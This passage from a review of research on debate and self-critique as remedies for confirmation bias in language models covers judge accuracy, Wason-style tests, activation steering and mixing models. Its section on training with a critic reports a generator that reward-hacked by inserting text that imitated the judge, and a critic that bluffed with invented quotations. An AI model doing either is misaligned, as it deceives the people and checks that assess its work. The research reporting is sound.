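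| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | 14% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 4% | 17% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | 37% | 84% |
| One that objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 70% | never agrees |

For the first critic, the calculation after an objection is

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.73 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14

The last critic, like an assigned opponent, objects to every answer, so the probability stays at 70%. A critic that objected to a random half of answers would be just as uninformative, because h and f would again be equal.

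Debate did not help gpt-oss-20B as a judge, even though objections from its critic, gpt-oss-120B, look highly informative in the table. The table's figures apply to a judge that hasn't examined the answer. On its own, gpt-oss-20B rejected about 60% of the wrong solutions, while the critic objected to only 47%. The critic could therefore help only with errors that the judge had missed, and it also approved some wrong solutions that the judge would have rejected.

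In the larger Qwen pair, by contrast, the judge rejected more wrong solutions after one critique without rejecting more right ones, which is what a remedy for a mistaken first answer has to achieve. It rejected about 36% of the wrong solutions without any debate and about 70% after the critique. Its rejections of right solutions fell slightly, from 6.4% to 4.6%.

With Claude Opus, the critic helped mainly by agreeing with correct solutions. The judge rejected about 35% of correct solutions on its own, but only about 1% after one critique. However, it also caught fewer wrong solutions, about 51% compared with 60% on its own. An opponent that must always disagree can't help the judge in this way.

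### Training with a critic

The experiments so far use debate to judge finished answers, but debate can also help train the model that writes them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model produces answers, a judge model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without doing the task better, for example by sounding authoritative.

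In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this on competition-style maths problems. The generator wrote a solution, the critic responded within a limit of 50 to 150 words, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. One model, about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both the generator's and the critic's roles. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

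Without a critic, the generator's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert text that imitated the judge's comments, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the generator kept most of its gains.

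At its best, the generator was right on 72.6% of new problems without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training with the correct answers instead of a judge reached 77.3%. The share of the gap that debate recovered was

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The 45% is a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. However, part of that lasting accuracy may come from slower training. They trained the debating model at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of its training examples improved its solutions, which could have delayed reward hacking even without a critic. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would help to separate the two effects.

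They then weakened the judge by turning off its extended reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, but adding a critic slowed it. When the generator could also reply to the critic, the judge's verdicts remained more reliable, and the generator was nearly as accurate as in debate with the stronger judge. Allowing the reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

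This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little, but their successful judges could check a critic's claims themselves. The weakened judge mostly could not, and its critic learned to bluff, often inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. A reply at least gave the generator a chance to correct such claims.

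The critic often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding brought no reward. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have risen, so the judge could learn less from the mere fact that it objected. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost all the problems. The limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

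Finding a mistake was also easier than getting the judge to accept it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too reluctant to change its first assessment. The second explanation would resemble confirmation bias, but they did not investigate which was correct.

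### Finding errors and changing minds

These experiments measure whether a judge detects a wrong answer, and most provide little evidence about whether it gives up a belief of its own. In 91% of the debates studied by Michael and colleagues, the judges began between 45% and 55% sure, so they had no strong opinion to overcome. Michael and colleagues say they did not test confirmation bias. Elasky and colleagues collected the judge's verdicts with and without a critic in separate runs, so the judge never had to retract an earlier verdict. The people tested by Carro and colleagues, however, did have to reconsider an answer they had already given.

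The grid puzzles come closest to showing how a biased check might work. In 89% to 100% of the cases where judges approved a wrong grid, they had accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it instead of against the puzzle. A wrong answer can easily pass this check because the proposer used the same rule to produce it. A judge who checks this way is like a student in Wason's experiment who tries only triples that fit a guess. A good critic can counter this by pointing to an example that the rule doesn't explain.

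When critics approved a wrong solution, they had also accepted the proposer's framing of the problem in 85% to 100% of cases. The critic always read the solution before taking a position, so the proposer's error could influence it too. These experiments don't show whether a critic would miss fewer errors if it first solved the problem independently.

A critic's claims must also be easy enough for the judge to check. Quotations, short programs and coloured grids are, but a long argument may not be, particularly if neither debater can locate its flaw. Even a checkable claim doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it, as with the program that failed on zero.

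The benefit of debate also depends on how much more knowledge or skill the debaters have than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested this by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had also written the solutions and critiques. The score with debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but the score without a critic rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt it was 1.9, too small to distinguish from chance. When one model played all three roles, the critic told the judge little that it could not work out for itself.

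## Can one model be made to argue against itself?

An alternative to debate that uses less compute is to have one model look for evidence against its own answer while it reasons. Researchers have tried to get models to do this by instructing them, training them and changing their activations directly.

### Wason's task for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's number-rule task to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without extended reasoning (thinking mode), for eleven set-ups in total. Each game began with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, proposed another triple and was told whether that triple fitted. Unlike Wason's students, it was never told whether a guess was right. A game counted as solved if any of the guesses matched the rule.

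Each starting triple fitted at least four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". There were 20 starting triples with four hidden rules each, so every set-up was tested in 80 games.

Jhaveri and colleagues used Wason's ratio of incompatible tests (triples that don't fit the current guess) to compatible ones. With ordinary instructions, the ratio was below 1 in all eleven set-ups, and the share of games solved ranged from 6% to 73%. This share tended to be higher in set-ups with higher ratios.

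Qwen3-32B was an exception to this pattern. Thinking mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, with almost seven in eight of its tests fitting its guess. It still learned more from its tests in thinking mode. Its first guess, made before any test, was right in 22.5% of games without thinking and 15% with it, so later guesses added about 10 points without thinking and 26 with it.

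Klayman and Ha's objection helps explain how. Suppose the starting triple is −1, −21, −81, the model guesses "all odd", and the rule is "all end in 1". The triple 3, 5, 7 fits the guess but not the rule, so this compatible test refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues describe their rules as generally broad, which would make such cases rare, but the test set includes narrow rules such as "all cube numbers".

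### Two instructions from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One, Think-in-Opposites, is to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. Suppose the game starts with 12, −36, −36, and the model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. It might then test 2, 4, 6, where they differ. If the hidden rule is "all even", this triple fits, which shows that the guess is wrong. The instruction resembles the "consider the opposite" prompts that reduced bias in people.

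Dual-Goal gives the model two rules to find. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, and all others MED. In the same game, the model would guess that DAX triples have equal last numbers and MED triples don't. It would learn that 2, 4, 6 is DAX, and perhaps later that 2, 4, 5 is MED. A triple that doesn't fit the first rule is now an example of the second, so the model has a reason to try such triples.

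| Average success | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six set-ups with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average rise from 42% to 56%. This matches the average across both instructions in the set-ups with thinking only. Some of the rise may come from extra computation. In the five thinking set-ups with token counts, the models wrote about 17% more tokens per turn with Think-in-Opposites and 38% more with Dual-Goal. But QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote less with Think-in-Opposites and still improved from 50% to 59%.

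With thinking turned off, Dual-Goal made results worse. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10%, and its first guess was correct in every game it solved, so testing never led it to the rule. Its first guesses were also right less than half as often as before, which suggests that stating two rules at once was itself difficult. The set-ups without thinking wrote at most about 24 tokens per turn, while those with thinking usually wrote over 1,000. A model that writes only its answer has no room to work out which triple would be a useful test.

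The average also hides large differences between kinds of rule. The next table covers the six set-ups with thinking.

| Hidden rule concerns | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd and even numbers | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive and negative numbers | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Other properties, such as primes | 65% | 71% | 57% |

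About 70% of Dual-Goal's net gain came from rules about sign, which made up only 15 of the 80 games. Perhaps a model that has seen only negative numbers starts to consider positive ones when it has to describe the triples that don't fit. Dual-Goal lowered success on rules about properties such as primes. Jhaveri and colleagues say that the benefits are not concentrated in one kind of rule, which is fair for Think-in-Opposites but not for Dual-Goal.

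Another experiment examined how models choose tests when they don't have to think of the right rule themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised the 8B model's ratio from 0.55 to 0.92 and its success from 69% to 78%. It roughly doubled the ratios of the two larger models, from about 0.9 and 1.0 to 1.9 and 2.0, but the 14B model solved no more games than before and the 32B model solved only two more out of 96. Extra incompatible tests seem to help mainly models that otherwise make too few.

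### Training a model to look for counterexamples

Prompting requires a separate instruction for each task, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train the behaviour into a model. They recorded the tests a model chose under Think-in-Opposites, then trained a model to choose the same tests when given only the ordinary instructions. The training set had 72,000 tests from games with different rules.

Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64% after training on its own recorded tests, slightly more than the instruction had achieved. Qwen3-8B's rise from 21% to 35% just missed statistical significance. The smaller model reached 44% when trained on the larger model's ordinary tests, and 59% when trained on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites tests. Much of the improvement therefore came from the better teacher, and seeking opposites added to it.

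They next tested whether the habit carried over to the Blicket test, a causal-learning task that psychologists designed for children. The model must work out which objects, called blickets, switch on a machine, and whether the machine needs at least one blicket, exactly one or all of them. Training raised the 32B model's success rate from 57% to 77%, but the 8B model's only from 32% to 34%. Giving the untrained 32B model a Think-in-Opposites instruction instead raised its success rate to 86%.

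The second transfer test was closer to the case where a chain of thought sticks with a wrong answer. The models attempted hard competition problems, and Jhaveri and colleagues told them when an answer was wrong and let them try again, up to five times.

| Problems solved within six attempts | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 33% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, Beyond AIME | 30% | 40% |
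| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, Beyond AIME | 52% | 54% |

Only the 8B model's gains are statistically significant, so the clear benefit appeared in the larger model on one transfer task and in the smaller model on the other. The 33% is also surprisingly low. Kang and colleagues measured 70.8% for Qwen3-8B on the same exam without retries, so something in this set-up, such as a length limit, may have lowered the untrained model's score.

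Even if the gain is real, it addresses only part of the problem. The models were told that their answers were wrong before they tried again, so they didn't have to doubt a first answer on their own. The training may have helped them think of alternatives they would otherwise have missed, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would weigh contrary evidence properly.

### Disagreement within a single chain

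Reasoning models may already have learned to disagree with themselves. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that such models do better partly because their chains of thought resemble a conversation between people with different views. They collected chains from two reasoning models and four ordinary ones on 8,262 problems, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts between views (such as "Wait, that can't be right"), and attempts to reconcile them.

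After adjustment for length, chains from QwQ-32B were 29 percentage points more likely to contain a conflict than chains from an ordinary model built on the same base. Gemini counted the conflicts, and its counts agreed well with a person's. Kim and colleagues also had Gemini divide each chain among imagined speakers. They tested this method on transcripts of real debates with the names removed, and Gemini assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but a chain has only one author, so there is no correct division to compare Gemini's with.

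To find out whether conversation improves reasoning, they changed the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, while it played a number game called Countdown. The player has to reach a target by combining given numbers. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

The researchers identified an activation pattern that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Strengthening it raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the pattern strengthened, each chain contained about six more checks of a result against the target and about one more conflict.

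The doubling depends heavily on which pattern the researchers strengthened. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns raised accuracy by only 4.2 points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones. In their statistical analysis, extra checking, backtracking and similar strategies accounted for less than a quarter of the effect. Something else about this pattern must have helped, but it may not have been disagreement.

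Their training experiments give more direct support. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for correct, properly formatted Countdown answers, conflicts became more common. They also first trained some models on correct solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38%, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But a Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so for Qwen the dialogues mostly made learning faster.

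These findings seem to clash with those of Kang and colleagues, who found that over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer already given, but the two teams counted different things. If a model writes "Wait, that can't be right", checks its work and returns to the same answer, Kang and colleagues count a confirmation, while the other team counts a conflict. Scalena and colleagues also found that words such as "wait" were about as common after a model had settled on its answer as before.

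Disagreement may also have most of its effect before the first answer appears, a part of the chain that Kang and colleagues did not examine. A Countdown player, for example, tries one combination after another and can tell by simple arithmetic when each one fails. An early effect would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning improved first answers far more than it improved reflection on them. This is still a conjecture, because Kim and colleagues did not record where in the chain the conflicts occurred or how often they overturned an answer.

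### When the question suggests the answer

A slanted question can also bias a chain of thought from the start. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* defines confirmation bias as a model's tendency to follow the answer that a prompt implies. Its main example is whether small amounts of the food additive MSG are harmful. A prompt that asks which health risks science has proved tends to elicit alleged harms, although the scientific consensus is that MSG is safe. This is closer to sycophancy than to the bias studied elsewhere in this field, because the favoured answer comes from the user.

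The remedy, MoLaCE, combines several versions of one model. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in their slant, record the model's activations for each, and average the differences to get a direction v. They then steer the model along v, as Cox and colleagues did with their "yes" direction. Seven steering strengths α, from −3 to 3, give seven versions of the model, some pushed towards the slant and some away from it. For each new token z after a prompt x, MoLaCE takes a weighted average of their predictions:

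P(z | x) = Σ w_α(x) × p_α(z | x)

The weights w depend on how closely the prompt's activations match v. Suppose only two versions have nonzero weight. If one has a weight of 0.25 and gives the word "safe" a probability of 0.3, and the other has a weight of 0.75 and gives it a probability of 0.7, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6. The versions never exchange arguments, so the "debate" in the title is only an analogy.

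The paper also argues that real debate can't remove this bias, because copies of a model that read the same slanted prompt will reinforce one another. In the test, four copies debated as peers and then voted. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, first with neutral prompts and then with negatively slanted ones.

| Model | Single answer | Peer debate | MoLaCE |
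| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 Mini | 27.0%, 21.2% | 30.3%, 17.2% | 45.1%, 43.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2%, 52.1% | 60.6%, 37.4% | 74.2%, 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8%, 42.7% | 33.3%, 28.3% | 51.1%, 52.1% |

The slant lowered Mistral's score by 12 points when it answered alone and by 23 after debate. The drop also grew for Phi, from 6 points to 13, but not for Llama. This supports the argument to some extent. However, the debate scores are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests that they come from only 99 of the roughly 800 questions. If so, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

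Results on other questions count against the idea that slanted wording makes debate fail. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, debate raised accuracy with negatively slanted prompts from 46.6% to 57.5% for Phi and from 60.3% to 73.3% for Mistral. On MMLU, debate lowered all three models' accuracy by 9 to 14 points even with neutral prompts, so slanted wording can't fully explain why debate failed there.

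Debate between opposing sides might give different results, but the paper doesn't test it. A debater told to argue that MSG is safe would have a prompt slanted the other way, so the two sides would no longer share a starting point. The judge would still need to read a neutral version of the question.

MoLaCE nearly closed the gap between neutral and slanted prompts, but it also raised accuracy on neutral ones. On MMLU, it raised Phi's accuracy with neutral prompts from 44% to 61%, even though slanted wording had not lowered Phi's accuracy on that set. Much of its benefit must therefore come from something other than removing the slant. Some of the prompt pairs contrast a true assumption with a false one, so the direction v may partly push the model towards true answers in general. The experiments leave out problems that need several steps of reasoning, where a model might commit to an answer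 of its own.

### Starting again

Another option is to abandon the chain and start a new one, so that the first chain's mistakes don't carry over. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared this with prolonging a single chain. To prolong a chain, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning. For the comparison, they used the same number of tokens on independent chains and took a vote among the answers. They tested three reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters on maths problems.

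On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% when left to stop by itself, after an average of 385 tokens. With longer reasoning, its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. A vote over independent chains with a budget of 16,000 tokens scored about 92%.

That 22-point advantage comes partly from forcing one chain to continue far past the point where it stopped being useful. The vote beat the best single chain by about 5 points and used over ten times as many tokens.

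The prolonged chains failed by becoming less consistent, not by holding on to their first answers. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each added "Wait" and found that their entropy, a measure of how widely they varied, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on GSM8K. Telling a model to keep thinking gives it no particular reason to reject its answer, and can lead it away from a right one. Independent chains avoid this problem, but as the voting arithmetic shows, they can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

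### Bringing in another model

In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) looked for a way for a model to keep revising its earlier answers without getting stuck on similar ones. They studied three methods of repeated revision, for example writing a critique and then a new version. They call a group of similar answers an attractor if a model that reaches it has less than a 10% chance of leaving at the next step. Across 27 combinations of method, model and problem set, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds.

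The task in one problem was to find the smallest n such that, in every convex polygon with 1,001 sides, any n diagonals are together at least as long as all the other diagonals combined. One run began with the right answer, 499,000, and kept it. Another made a different mistake in each of its first three attempts, then produced a long, false argument about regular polygons in its fourth and repeated it in every later attempt.

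This pair shows that an attractor can be a right answer that the model has good reason to keep. In 15.4% of cases where two runs on the same problem both ended in attractors, exactly one run had reached a right answer. Rance and colleagues infer that at least 7.7% of attractors trapped the model in a wrong answer to a problem it could have solved. The true share may be higher, since two runs can both get stuck on wrong answers.

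The proposed remedy is to pick a model at random for each step. The main mixture combined gpt-oss-120B with two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The share of runs that entered an attractor early was 21.2 percentage points lower with this mixture than with gpt-oss-120B alone. Raising the temperature or rewording the problem at each step did not clearly help gpt-oss-120B find more right answers, so random variation within one model was not an adequate substitute for mixing models.

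On one problem from a mathematical olympiad set, a weaker model, Gemma, helped gpt-oss-120B reach the correct answer. Alone, gpt-oss-120B kept answering 17,424, which is 132². Its method was nearly right but wrongly counted some even numbers. Gemma often answered 132 and made worse mistakes. When gpt-oss-120B had to combine the two answers, it detected the inconsistency and changed its answer to 263, then in the next round to 263², or 69,169, which is correct. Gemma's wrong answer led gpt-oss-120B to re-examine its work, even though Gemma had not been instructed to disagree.

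With the same number of attempts, the mixed runs had 3.3 percentage points higher coverage than independent sampling from the same three models. Coverage is the share of problems for which a right answer appears at any stage, even if a later revision discards it. The independent sampling also used the weaker models for two thirds of its attempts. The mixed runs' advantage over independent sampling from gpt-oss-120B alone is smaller, at about 1.9 points.

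Simple mixing made the single final answer less accurate than using gpt-oss-120B throughout, because switching models changed right answers as well as wrong ones. Rance and colleagues therefore used the weaker models at first and gradually phased them out. Final accuracy was then 2.2 points higher on the olympiad problems and 2.3 points higher on a set of games than with the same revision method using only gpt-oss-120B. They did not compare these final answers with a vote over independent attempts.
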